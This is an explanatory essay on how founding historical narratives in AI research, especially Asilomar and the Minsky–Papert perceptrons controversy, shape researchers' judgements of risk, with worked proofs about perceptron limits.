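# How founding historical narratives in AI research communities shape their judgements of risk

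## What is a founding narrative, and how can its influence be studied?

A founding narrative is a story about a past episode that a community retells to explain what it is and what it has learned. Nations tell such stories about wars and revolutions, and scientific fields tell them about discoveries, feuds and lean years. Artificial intelligence (AI) is about seventy years old and already has many. Newcomers soon hear about a book that stopped work on neural networks, and about "winters" when the money ran out. The episode doesn't have to come from the field's beginning, so a story about 2023 can be a founding narrative if a community has come to explain itself by it.

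Researchers also use these stories as evidence. Someone who expects the present boom to end badly may point to earlier booms that did. Someone who doubts that a company will put safety before profit may point to November 2023, when the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive and had to take him back within five days. In both cases a story about the past supports a risk judgement, which is an estimate of how likely and how bad a harm is, or a decision based on such an estimate, such as whether to sign an open letter or delay a product. It is much harder to find out whether the story produced the judgement or was added to one the speaker had already reached on other grounds.

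### Event, record, retelling and lesson

People talking about "the history" of a field tend to mix up four things: an event, the record of it, retellings of it, and the lessons drawn from it. One such event is the publication in 1969 of *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book on what simple neural networks can and cannot compute. The record is whatever survives from the time and lets a historian check what happened, such as the text itself, grant files, letters, conference programmes, and the testimony of people who were there. A retelling is any later account, whether in a textbook, a lecture or a conversation. The lesson is what the teller wants the listener to conclude, for instance that one should distrust proofs that an approach can never work, or distrust experts who compete for the same grants.

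The lesson drawn from a founding story may be sound even if the story is inaccurate, or foolish even if the story is accurate, because one case is seldom enough to settle a general rule. Showing that a story is a myth therefore does not show that its lesson is wrong.

Retellings can become fixed as collective memory or as official history. Collective memory is what a group remembers of its past and passes on, as distinct from what the records show. An official history is the version of a past dispute that becomes standard in a field, and it usually suits the side that is dominant at the time. The two can differ within a field, with researchers telling each other a rather different story from the one in their textbooks.

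### The communities and their episodes

Four overlapping communities tell most of the founding narratives in AI research. Academic AI researchers work in universities and meet through learned societies such as the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Company laboratories, among them OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, build the most capable systems and recruit heavily from university departments. The AI safety community consists of researchers and organisations concerned mainly with severe harm from advanced AI, including existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The AI ethics community consists of researchers concerned mainly with harms of deployed AI, such as bias, surveillance and the concentration of power. Each community has its own favourite stories. People who study existential risk,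 for example, look back to scientists who raised the alarm after the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. *Existential Risk and Science Governance* describes this as a prominent narrative about science and catastrophe.

The AI episodes span almost seven decades. John McCarthy and colleagues coined the field's name in a 1955 proposal and held a summer workshop at Dartmouth College the next year. Two approaches soon competed. Symbolic AI, which was built from explicit rules and symbols, dominated from the 1960s to the 1980s. Connectionism, the ancestor of today's deep learning, used networks of simple units that learn from examples. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that machines might carry out human instructions in ways that nobody wanted, and in 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described a machine that could design machines better than itself.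 Minsky and Papert's book followed in 1969. An AI winter is a period in which funding for AI and confidence in it fell sharply. By the usual account there were two, which Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, places in the mid-1970s and the early 1990s. Neural networks returned to prominence after 2012. In December 2020 Google and Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, parted in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. The OpenAI board crisis followed in 2023.

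### From a story to a judgement of risk

Founding narratives can influence judgements of risk by supplying the cases people use to estimate probabilities. To estimate the chance of an outcome, people often choose a reference class, the set of past cases to which they compare a new case, and ask for the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in that class. The cases that come to mind from a founding narrative are usually very few. A researcher might remember two AI booms and believe that funding collapsed after both, which gives a raw base rate of 100%. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction for small samples, adds one imaginary case in which the outcome occurred and one in which it did not. If the outcome occurred *k* times in *n* cases, the estimate for the next case is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), here 3/4. If a historian then persuades the researcher that one of the collapses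 never happened, the estimate drops to 2/4. Revising one case would barely change an estimate based on two hundred.

Katja Grace of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation in the AI safety community, made such a comparison carefully and listed where the precedent failed to fit, which few people do when they cite one in conversation. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, began with six features that made preparation for AI risk look unpromising to an analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell. The danger is novel, few eminent scientists worry about it, the prediction is complicated, the proposed measures are of little use unless the danger is real, they bring little feedback, and work on them starts fifteen years or more ahead. Grace then asked whether an earlier effort shared these features. This was the 1975 meeting at Asilomar in California, where biologists wrote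 safety rules for genetic engineering. If that effort had shared them and still succeeded, they would be weaker reasons to doubt preparation for AI risk. The likeness was partial. The biologists' problem was probably less novel than AI risk and had stronger backing from leading people in the field, but it was about as speculative, and most of the precautions would also have been wasted if the danger had been imaginary.

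Founding narratives can also affect whom people trust. People use shared stories to recognise who belongs, and they tend to believe those who do. This is partly sensible, since someone who knows why an earlier programme failed probably knows other useful things. But it also means that people can take a warning less seriously because it comes from an outsider. In 2008 the AAAI's president convened a panel of leading AI researchers on the long-term effects of their work. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported overall scepticism about an "intelligence explosion" and large-scale loss of control, and suggested outreach to people outside the field about how unlikely such outcomes were. In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides of a later talk, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and that panellists had found them too alarmist.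 The panellists may have discounted the warnings because they came from outsiders, but it is equally possible that they read the arguments and thought them weak.

A founding narrative can also affect what researchers feel safe saying. If a field believes that exaggerated promises brought on its worst years, a colleague who makes dramatic forecasts, whether of doom or of plenty, looks like a danger to everyone's grants. The AI specialists whom Galanos interviewed reported that hype could harm their research by leading people to expect or fear more than they could deliver, but many also admitted to exaggerating slightly to win funds. Such professional pressures make risk judgements harder to measure, because a public statement may show what a researcher believes or only what the researcher thinks it safe to say.

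### How researchers study such stories

Sociologists of scientific controversy go back to a dispute and try to see it as it looked before anyone had won. The British sociologist Harry Collins did this with the physicists who argued in the 1970s over Joseph Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves. The first step is to show that the same result could reasonably be read in more than one way before the dispute was settled, which is called interpretative flexibility. Other laboratories built detectors and found nothing, but a null result counts against the waves only if the detector works, and the obvious way to prove that it works is to detect the waves. Since the measurements alone could not end the argument, the sociologist next asks what did, perhaps a persuasive critic, the reputations of the parties, or a loss of money or patience. The last step is to connect that ending to the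 wider society in which the scientists worked.

Once a dispute has closed, accounts of it tend to leave out the flexibility, and this is how an official history forms. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, describe the same habit in accounts of technology. People who look back on a successful invention forget the organisational and material accidents it once depended on, and they credit the device itself. Controversy studies use interviews with the participants, published papers, laboratory notes and letters. They are the best way to discover what a later story leaves out. They cannot show how people who entered the field thirty years later use the story, and because the method treats winners and losers alike, it does not by itself establish who was right.

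The study of collective memory starts with the later generations. Maurice Halbwachs, the French sociologist who founded the field in the 1920s, held that individuals remember with the help of frameworks provided by their families, churches and social classes, and that groups rebuild the past to fit present concerns. His 1941 book traced how Christians had located the scenes of the Gospels at different spots in the Holy Land as their beliefs and institutions changed. The sociologist Eviatar Zerubavel has studied the social rules of remembering, including the choice of where a story begins. For example, the 1969 book *Perceptrons* looks like a correction in a history of neural networks that opens with the enthusiasm of the late 1950s, but like an assault in one that opens with the book itself.

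The evidence here consists of textbooks, anniversaries, monuments, speeches and calendars. It shows what a group commemorates in public but is weak evidence of what any one member believes. It also does not establish the direction of influence. Licata (2022) defines collective memories as shared representations of a group's past, based on a common identity, and describes two views of them. In one, the past influences the present, and in the other, the present influences how people picture the past. Both can be true of the same story. If AI researchers who are cautious today tell gloomy stories about the 1970s, the stories may have made them cautious, or they may have chosen those stories because they were already cautious.

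Historians and sociologists have only begun to apply this approach to AI, and Pereira-Fariña and Bassi are still arguing for its use. They say that a record of events is incomplete without a study of how different groups remember them, and that such a study would help explain how society assesses AI.

#### Remembered futures

The sociology of expectations is the study of how promises and fears about a technology attract money, people and rules. Its practitioners examine what effects a forecast has while people believe it, rather than whether it is correct. Brown and Michael added two terms to describe the role of memory. "Retrospecting prospects" means recalling how the future once looked, and "prospecting retrospects" means using that recollection to argue about the future now.

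Brown and Michael studied xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs into people. In the early 1990s it seemed close, and a leading British company expected clinical trials in 1996. They compared documents going back two decades or more with focus groups of the public and in-depth interviews of researchers, surgeons, policy people and others involved. Nearly everyone they interviewed gave the same account of the field's past, one of early promise followed by disappointment. The interviewees disagreed about whether it applied to stem cells, which had become the new source of hope. A kidney surgeon thought it did not, arguing that putting a pig's kidney into a human goes against basic biology, whereas there was no reason to expect comparable obstacles with stem cells. A biotechnologist at the Roslin Institute, the Scottish centre known for cloning, expected stem cells to meet the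 same obstacles, because researchers in both fields had to raise money and therefore had to hype their work.

So two people can agree on every detail of a founding narrative and still draw opposite lessons from it, because they put the new case into different reference classes. The surgeon classified technologies by their biology, while the biotechnologist classified them by their finances.

Brown and Michael attribute part of the difference to people's distance from the laboratory. They borrow the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's idea of a "certainty trough", in which people who produce a piece of knowledge are unsure of it because they know its weaknesses, those who only use it are confident, and outsiders or competitors are unsure. Researchers close to primary work in biotechnology were the ones who generalised the disappointment from one technology to the next. The study is small, though,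 and Brown and Michael call it a snapshot. The interviewers also invited people to apply the story of promise and disappointment to newer fields, so the answers cannot show how often people would have done so unprompted. The interviewees also had interests at stake. Brown and Michael point out that predicting stem cells will disappoint makes it slightly harder for stem-cell researchers to find allies, so the interviewees were competing for support as well as giving their opinions.

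#### Groups and their charters

Psychologists approach the question through group membership. Social identity is the part of a person's self-image that comes from belonging to a group. The theory that Henri Tajfel and John Turner published in 1979 holds that people want this part to be positive, so they compare their own group favourably with others. The theory grew out of experiments that Tajfel and colleagues ran on schoolboys in Bristol. The experimenters told the boys that they had been grouped by, for example, their preference for paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, but the assignment was random. Each boy then divided points worth money between two others whom he knew only by code number and group. The boys favoured their own group, and would often accept fewer points for it if that widened its lead over the other. Because the assignment was random, the experiments are strong evidence that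 group membership caused the favouritism. But the groups had only just been formed, so the results cannot show what a shared history adds.

In *How the past weighs on the present*, Liu and Hilton (2005) treat certain histories of nations and ethnic groups as charters, meaning accounts of a group's origin and mission that define its rights and duties, justify its standing towards other groups and suggest how it should act. For example, "We defeated tyranny" describes a past event and also implies how members should respond to the next tyrant. On this view, nations with similar interests can respond differently to the same crisis because they have different charters.

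Surveys provide much of the evidence. Liu et al. (2009) compared the people whom respondents in different countries nominated as important in world history. In four of the six samples that named both men, respondents judged George W. Bush more negatively than Adolf Hitler. The finding dates from the aftermath of the Iraq War and suggests that current politics can quickly change even the most settled judgements of history. A survey of this kind cannot show whether anybody acts on the ranking. *Uses of the past*, a review of the psychological literature, finds a similar gap in the wider literature, where theorists have concentrated on how groups produce collective memories and paid less attention to how people mobilise them. Extending charters from nations to AI researchers requires a further inference, since nobody is born into a laboratory and people can leave one more easily than a country.

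### A worked example: how biologists remember Asilomar

The 1975 meeting at Asilomar is well documented and shows what these methods can do together. In 1972 Paul Berg and colleagues at Stanford joined DNA from a monkey virus that causes cancer with DNA from *E. coli*, a human gut bacterium. The obvious next step was to put the product into living bacteria, but Berg held off after a fellow scientist, Bob Pollack, raised concerns. In July 1974 a committee under Berg called for a voluntary moratorium on some experiments of this kind, and by Grace's account everyone observed it. According to *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024), about 140 scientists, with a handful of lawyers and journalists, spent four days in February 1975 discussing the conditions for ending it. They recommended that the work resume behind physical and biological barriers, and the US National Institutes of Health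 made the recommendations conditions for funding. James Watson, Stanley Cohen and Joshua Lederberg voted against the organisers' document. The organisers had kept military uses and the genetic engineering of human beings off the agenda.

J. Benjamin Hurlbut, a scholar of science and its politics, has studied how the Asilomar meeting is remembered in several works, including the chapter *Remembering the Future*. In *CRISPR Democracy*, a 2015 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Hurlbut, Sheila Jasanoff and Krishanu Saha distinguish the conference from what they call "Asilomar-in-memory". In the remembered version, far-sighted scientists saw a danger, governed themselves and earned the public's trust. Berg gave a classic retelling in *Nature* in 2008, crediting the meeting with allowing geneticists to "push research to its limits" without endangering public health.

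The three, however, also describe what this memory leaves out. The participants did not consider the deliberate release of modified organisms because they felt unable to assess those risks reliably. Genetically modified crops later became the subject of lawsuits, boycotts and a case at the World Trade Organization. No one from the developing world attended. The meeting also did not win trust immediately, and Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

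The essay is mainly about how this memory affected a later judgement about who should decide. In 2015 biologists had a new tool, CRISPR, that could edit genes cheaply and precisely, and could in principle alter human embryos in ways that descendants would inherit. Berg and David Baltimore, both organisers of the 1975 meeting, joined a call for a moratorium on such changes. The US national academies of science and medicine then announced an international summit, citing Asilomar as a precedent. In Hurlbut and colleagues' account, scientists first narrow the question to the risks they know best. Because those risks are technical, the public has to defer to scientists. When someone raises a wider question, such as whether a change is fair or what kinds of change are acceptable at all, scientists can treat it as a failure to understand the science. The memory of a past success makes each stage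 seem like ordinary prudence. In a January 2025 essay in *Science*, excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, Hurlbut added that such self-regulation may secure acquiescence for a while but has ended up creating distrust.

Those who regard Asilomar as hard-won experience can point to Berg's explanation of its success. He credited the narrow focus that critics deplore, because it kept participants to plausible risks that experts could do something about. Laboratory safety did improve. Biologists have also examined the story critically. Blue and Hogan describe a follow-up meeting twenty-five years later, attended by many of the original organisers, where participants agreed that the old model no longer suited a polarised and heavily commercial field. Yet fifteen years after that, Berg helped to organise a meeting on gene editing in the style of the original, with more room for ethicists.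 The story thus kept a strong influence even after people who had helped to create it openly doubted the model.

Hurlbut shows that influential people cited Asilomar when they decided how to handle gene editing, but not that they would have decided differently without it. An academy of scientists has its own reasons to prefer committees of scientists. The critics also retell the history in a way that supports a lesson. They present the fight over modified crops as the public reopening questions that Asilomar had excluded, but farmers and consumers might have objected to the crops whatever 140 biologists had discussed in 1975.

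People still use the story. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, 300 people from six continents met at the same place in February 2025 for "The Spirit of Asilomar". Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) compares the two gatherings as performances in which scientists took on responsibility by speaking of it before witnesses. It finds continuity in the relation between the performers and their publics.

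AI researchers have also borrowed the setting. The AAAI panel met at Asilomar in February 2009. Horvitz and Selman said they chose it chiefly because it is a fabulous place for reflection, but also for its "broad symbolism". They hoped to produce a report as crisp and digestible as the biologists' had been, but insisted that the similarity ended there, because the biologists had faced an urgent problem while AI was progressing gracefully and rather slowly. In later slides, Selman reduced this explanation to one line stating that the meeting was modelled on the one held in 1975.

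Another group of AI researchers met at Asilomar in January 2017 and adopted 23 principles. Blue and Hogan trace this meeting to the model biologists set in 1975, and Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* says the choice of site was no coincidence. The organisers' account, the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), does not mention the biologists, so the case that the organisers had the precedent in mind rests on later writers.

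### Four tests

Claims about a founding narrative's influence differ greatly in how much they assert. Four questions, ordered from easiest to hardest, help to distinguish them.

Researchers can check whether a founding story circulates by looking at textbooks, speeches, interviews and anniversaries. The Asilomar story clearly does, since scientists and commentators have applied it to synthetic biology, geoengineering, gene editing and AI. But circulation is weak evidence of influence, because people repeat many stories that don't affect what they do.

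Whether a founding narrative matches the historical record is a question for historians, and the answer is seldom a plain yes or no. The moratorium, the guidelines and the improvement in laboratory safety all happened, but public trust did not follow promptly. Accuracy is not evidence of influence, because people can ignore a true story or act on a false one. But researchers need to check a story's accuracy to tell whether it improved or worsened the judgements it influenced.

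One way to study a founding narrative's influence is to check whether people cite it when they judge risk. This requires minutes, reports or interviews from the time of the decision, because later recollections are likely to make events seem more orderly than they were. The academies' appeal to Asilomar in 2015 is evidence of this kind. But a citation is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because people often settle on a conclusion and then look for a precedent. The surgeon and the biotechnologist who disagreed about stem cells could both have cited the same one.

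To establish that a founding narrative affects judgements of risk, researchers must test whether the judgement changes when the story does. They could run an experiment that randomly assigns people different analogies, or study a community that revises its history while little else changes. Asilomar is not such a case, but its use in AI gives a slight reason to doubt that the story determines the judgement. The 2009 panel took as its symbol scientists who had stopped their own work out of caution, yet it concluded that nothing was urgent. Five years later, Selman reported that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds about the risks. The main reason given was that machine perception had started to work.

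## Did a book by Minsky and Papert end early research on neural networks?

Newcomers to AI often hear this story. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, built the perceptron, a network of simple units that learned from examples to recognise shapes. The US Office of Naval Research (ONR) paid for the work and presented it to the press in 1958, and newspapers promised a machine that would soon perceive the world by itself. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), from the rival camp of symbolic AI, published *Perceptrons*. They proved that such a network could not even compute "exclusive or", the logical function that is true when exactly one of two statements is true. Funders withdrew and researchers left. A few researchers carried on in obscurity until 1986, when a new way of training networks with several layers showed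 that the critics had been wrong.

Historians still largely say that the book ended early research on neural networks. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), a history of the rivalry between symbolic AI and connectionism, calls the book an excommunication with definitive consequences, but adds that its effects probably went beyond what Minsky and Papert intended. An essay in Triple Ampersand (2020) reports a stronger version, in which the book led to an AI winter and a decade and a half without any AI research. That version is false, since symbolic researchers built the first expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules, in those years.

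The story claims both that Minsky and Papert proved neural networks to be a dead end and that their book caused the research to stop. Anyone can check the first claim with a little algebra. The best guide to the second is *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), a doctoral thesis supervised at Edinburgh by Donald MacKenzie, the sociologist who described the "certainty trough".

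### What Minsky and Papert proved

A threshold unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. With inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂, weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and threshold *θ*, the output is 1 exactly when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ > *θ*. Such a unit can compute "and" with both weights set to 1 and a threshold of 1.5, because the total exceeds 1.5 only when both inputs are 1. For "exclusive or", each of the four possible input pairs imposes a condition on the weights and threshold.

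| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Required output | Condition on the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ *θ* |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | *w*₁ > *θ* |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | *w*₂ > *θ* |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *θ* |

Adding the two middle conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*θ*. The top row requires *θ* to be non-negative, so 2*θ* is at least as large as *θ*, and *w*₁ + *w*₂ > *θ*. This contradicts the bottom row, so no choice of weights and threshold satisfies all four conditions. Geometrically, the four inputs are the corners of a square, and the unit can only divide them with a straight line. No straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other.

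Adding one unit solves the problem. This "hidden" unit, *h*, receives both inputs with weights of 1 and has a threshold of 1.5, so it switches on only when both inputs are on. The output unit receives *x*₁ and *x*₂ with weights of 1 and *h* with a weight of −2, and has a threshold of 0.5. Its total, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*h*, is 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four rows of the table, so it switches on only for the middle two, as "exclusive or" requires.

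All of this was already known by 1969. *Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks* (Liu, 2024) points out that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had proved in 1943 that threshold units arranged in layers can compute any function with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. Olazaran found a 1961 review by J. K. Hawkins that used "exclusive or" to illustrate the limits of a single layer and recommended adding more. The difficulty was training networks with more than one layer. Rosenblatt's rule for one layer of adjustable weights corrected them after each wrong answer, and he had proved that it would find a solution in a finite number of steps if one existed. But when a network with hidden units gives a wrong answer, the error does not show which hidden unit should have behaved differently. Hawkins reported that nobody had found a general way to decide.

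The perceptrons in Minsky and Papert's book were also more capable than a single threshold unit. Between a "retina" of on-off points and the output unit was a layer of detectors, fixed in advance, each of which received signals from some of the points. If one detector may receive signals from every point, such a machine can compute any function of the retina, so there are no limits to prove. Minsky and Papert therefore required each detector to depend on only a small part of the retina, since parallel machines were attractive because they combined many simple, local pieces of evidence. They defined the order of a perceptron as the largest number of points that feed any one detector. "Exclusive or" needs only order 2, because the hidden unit described above can serve as a detector, so a perceptron in the book's sense can compute it, contrary to the popular story.

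Their theorem concerned parity, which is whether the number of active points is odd. "Exclusive or" is the smallest case. They proved that for a retina of *n* points, at least one detector must receive signals from all *n*. Suppose a perceptron of order *k*, whose detectors each use at most *k* points, computes parity. Since parity depends only on how many points are active, averaging the perceptron over every rearrangement of the points leaves its answers correct. The total reaching the output unit then depends only on the number *m* of active points, and because no detector uses more than *k* points, this total is a polynomial in *m* of degree at most *k*. It must exceed the threshold when *m* is odd but not when *m* is even, so it crosses the threshold *n* times as *m* goes from 0 to *n*. Only a polynomial of degree *n* or more can do that, so *k* is at least *n*.

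Minsky and Papert also studied connectedness, or whether a figure is all in one piece. One of their proofs has the same structure as the "exclusive or" problem, but on a larger scale. It uses detectors that each cover a small area, and a figure so long that no detector covers both its ends. The figure starts in two pieces. A small change at either end joins them, but making both changes leaves the figure in pieces again. The machine is right about the joined figures only if each change alone raises the total above the threshold. Because no detector covers both ends, the effects of the two changes add, so making both raises the total further and the machine wrongly declares the last figure connected.

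These theorems are correct, and later networks did not refute them. Minsky and Papert wrote only a short passage about networks with several trainable layers. In it, they recorded their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and said that confirming or rejecting this judgement was an important research problem. They had proved strict limits for one class of machine, but their guess about multilayer networks was wrong.

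### Who had already left by 1969

Olazaran interviewed 42 people, most of them in the autumn of 1989, including Minsky, Papert, several early builders of neural networks and two officials who had funded research at ONR. He also used the papers, reviews and press coverage of the time. He could not interview Rosenblatt, who had died in a boating accident in 1971.

Two of the three large American projects had left the field before the book came out. At Stanford University, Bernard Widrow and his students could not find a good way to train networks with more than one adjustable layer. By the mid-1960s they were applying their learning rule to antennas and telephone systems, with considerable success. At the Stanford Research Institute, funding for Charles Rosen's Minos machine ran out in 1966. Rosen's group turned to a symbolic project, a mobile robot called Shakey, and needed up to two years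 to persuade the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the Pentagon's main source of large research grants, to fund it. Rosen recalled that some of the people they had to persuade disliked perceptrons.

Rosenblatt continued his research, but with little money. Marvin Denicoff, an ONR official, told Olazaran that ONR could offer about $40,000 or $50,000 at a time, while ARPA could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions, and that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums well before the book appeared. There were other causes too. Growth in federal science spending slowed from about 1965, and the Mansfield Amendment, a rule attached to the Pentagon's 1970 budget, required Pentagon-funded research to have a direct military use. At a tribute after Rosenblatt's death, the head of biology at Cornell blamed that amendment for the loss of Rosenblatt's grants and, in the passage Olazaran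 quotes, did not mention Minsky and Papert.

The book was published in 1969, so it cannot have driven out people who had left by 1966. Its arguments could have, because they were older than the book. Minsky had criticised perceptrons in print in 1961 and had quarrelled with Rosenblatt at conferences. He and Papert began their joint study around 1963, partly, as Minsky told Olazaran, because people were seeking money for bigger machines that did not seem to be producing progress. Early neural-network researchers confirmed to Olazaran that the criticism was already doing damage by the mid-1960s, and he concludes that the book gave a "last push" to a field in crisis.

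It is harder to say how much of that crisis the critics caused. The researchers who blamed them were speaking some twenty-five years later and had an obvious reason to prefer an outside cause. Rosenblatt's own 1962 book points to a cause within the field. He had already listed fifteen unsolved problems, among them how to train the earlier layers of a network and how to separate a figure from its background, which he counted among the "most baffling impediments" to progress.

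Some researchers continued to work on neural networks through the 1970s, including Teuvo Kohonen in Finland, Christoph von der Malsburg in Germany, Stephen Grossberg in Boston and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan. They mostly worked in closer contact with brain science and psychology than with AI. The use of neural networks as a route to intelligent machines nearly disappeared, especially in the United States.

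Minsky took credit for ending early research on neural networks. In 1981 he told *The New Yorker* that several thousand papers had appeared on perceptrons before the book "put a stop to those". He said the book had been too good, because he and Papert had settled all the easy questions and left nothing for students to do. Symbolic AI was dominant in 1981, so Minsky had little to be ashamed of, though his account sounds like a confession.

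### How one reading became the official history

This dispute shows interpretative flexibility, since the same theorems could be read as showing a serious defect or a lifelike weakness, depending on what one wanted the machine for. David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, reviewed the book in 1970 and accepted the theorems. But Block wrote that people cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or an even number of dots, or easily tell which of the two patterns on the book's cover is connected. Rosenblatt wanted to model human perception, so a machine that failed where people fail was a fairly good model. Minsky and Papert compared perceptrons with an ordinary computer, which can settle both questions with a short program and very little memory.

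The two sides also disagreed about the role of the single-layer perceptron. Block considered it a "temporary handhold" on the way to richer networks and thought Minsky and Papert had mistaken it for the final design. Widrow similarly told Olazaran that they had defined the perceptron so narrowly that they could prove it incapable of anything, while his own group had already moved on to more complicated systems. Olazaran criticises Block and Widrow's side for appealing to the brain when their machines performed badly and to performance when the machines did well.

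The theorems did not show that the whole approach was hopeless, but many people came to believe that they did. Olazaran's *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996) attributes this belief to the rise of symbolic AI as an institution, with its own authorities and ways of allocating resources. A small circle at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of the money that ARPA and the Air Force gave to AI research between 1964 and 1974, according to figures from the sociologist James Fleck cited by Cardon and colleagues. The circle also had privileged access to digital computers, which suited step-by-step programs and were rapidly becoming cheaper and faster. Rosenblatt's first machine, by contrast, stored its weights in dials turned by electric motors.

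By 1976, neural networks were no longer a rival to symbolic AI. That year Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of symbolic AI, cited the lack of any specific competing hypothesis as evidence for their own. A student who entered the field then would have learned of the dispute as a settled matter, if at all. Olazaran had to search hard for details of the early neural network projects.

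Connectionism returned in the 1980s. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how to train hidden units by back-propagation. The method replaces the abrupt threshold with a smooth curve, so that researchers can use calculus to measure how much each weight contributed to the error, working backwards from the output one layer at a time. With this revival, people began to use the book that had supposedly proved the approach worthless to explain why a good approach had been neglected. Grossberg wrote in 1989 of the book's "dampening effects" and of Minsky and Papert's political hostility. Minsky reportedly expressed regret at its chilling effect. Both versions of the history credit the book with immense influence, which suited each side in turn.

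Olazaran's own explanation has a weakness in its method. He follows Collins and another sociologist, Bruno Latour, in holding that the outcome of a controversy determines which side counts as technically superior, so technical superiority cannot explain why the controversy ended. He adopted this rule before he began, and no interview could have overturned it. Much of his evidence fits a simpler account, in which researchers left because nobody could train the networks they wanted and came back when somebody could. But that account does not explain everything. Olazaran reports that Paul Werbos, who had worked out a form of back-propagation in the 1970s, met strong resistance when he tried to apply it to neural networks. The best evidence that the official history did harm is that people could have used the method for years and did not.

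### Papert's Snow White

Papert (1988) gave his side when connectionism was fashionable again, retelling the standard history as a fairy tale in *One AI or Many?*. Cybernetics, the post-war study of control in animals and machines, has two daughters. The natural one builds models of the mind from neurons, and the artificial one builds them from computer programs. They get on well until a rich monarch, Lord DARPA (ARPA's later name), arrives. The artificial sister wants all his money, so she sends two huntsmen, Minsky and Papert, to kill her sister and bring back the heart. They return with a book, but the heart they show the world is a pig's. The natural sister, Snow White, lives on in a few loyal laboratories until her prince wakes her.

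Papert admitted that there was "some hostility" behind the research, and that he and Minsky had thought misguided practical projects were wasting money and effort. But he denied that they had meant to kill research on neural networks. More than half the book, he wrote, consisted of "pro-perceptron" findings about surprising things that perceptrons can do. They had wanted to know which tasks suit such a machine. A small perceptron can easily tell triangles from squares, for example, but only an enormous one can judge whether a figure is connected. He blamed the book's effect on AI researchers' habit of looking for one mechanism that would explain all intelligence, which led them to read a careful account of what one mechanism could not do as a judgement on the whole approach.

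Papert and Olazaran agree that the theorems did not justify abandoning neural networks, but they differ over who was responsible. Olazaran observes that by 1988 Papert had an interest in distancing himself from that verdict. The book's text is also less friendly than Papert remembered, and its purpose could be hostile even if most of its pages were favourable. In it, he and Minsky described the results of hundreds of perceptron projects as generally disappointing, and their own motive as a "therapeutic compulsion" to dispel a misconception that threatened to haunt the field.

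Papert also doubted that the revived field of neural networks was in good health. He cited an experiment in which a network trained by back-propagation needed 2,232 training cycles to learn "exclusive or", which has only four cases. He and Minsky suspected that the whole revival rested on toy problems and that networks would scale very badly. This intuition also proved wrong, because bigger networks trained on more data later became the basis of modern AI. Papert's remark that the celebrated demonstrations of the 1980s ran on small computers and could easily have been done in 1970 has held up better. He meant that supercomputers had not caused the revival. If he was right, hardware alone cannot explain the lost time.

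### What the survivors learned

Researchers who now work on deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, remember a second period of neglect that had little to do with Minsky and Papert. Cardon and colleagues date it from 1995 to 2007. Conferences rejected papers on neural networks, and the small group around Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio relied on support from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. A computer-vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues in 2018 that nobody in his laboratory wanted to have lunch with LeCun when LeCun was a guest professor there.

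The opponents this time were fellow specialists in machine learning who preferred support-vector machines. These have a convex error function, whose surface has a single valley, so a downhill search is sure to reach the bottom. A neural network's error surface has many valleys, and a search may get stuck in a poor one. In 2007 the organisers of the main conference on neural computation rejected the group's papers, so the group held its own meeting in a Vancouver hotel. LeCun gave a talk there called "Who Is Afraid of Non-convex Loss Functions?" and said the field was suffering from an epidemic of "convexitis".

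The vindication came in October 2012, when a network built by Hinton's student Alex Krizhevsky won an image classification contest. Within six years, the episode had become a legend. The researcher quoted by Cardon and colleagues recalled an error rate of 17%, against about 27% for the next best entry. The official figures were 15.3% and 26.2%, so his numbers were slightly high but the gap was about right. He also remembered Krizhevsky as practically a boy of seventeen who had been locked in a room until the program worked.

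These researchers conclude that a confident majority of experts can sideline a correct approach. Hinton said in an August 2017 interview that those who believed thoughts were symbolic expressions had "just made a huge mistake". LeCun argued the same year that when experiments show something that theory does not guarantee, the theory is at fault. In their 2015 *Nature* review of deep learning, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton recalled that the machine-learning community had largely abandoned neural networks in the late 1990s because it feared that training would get stuck in poor local minima, which turned out to be a minor problem in practice.

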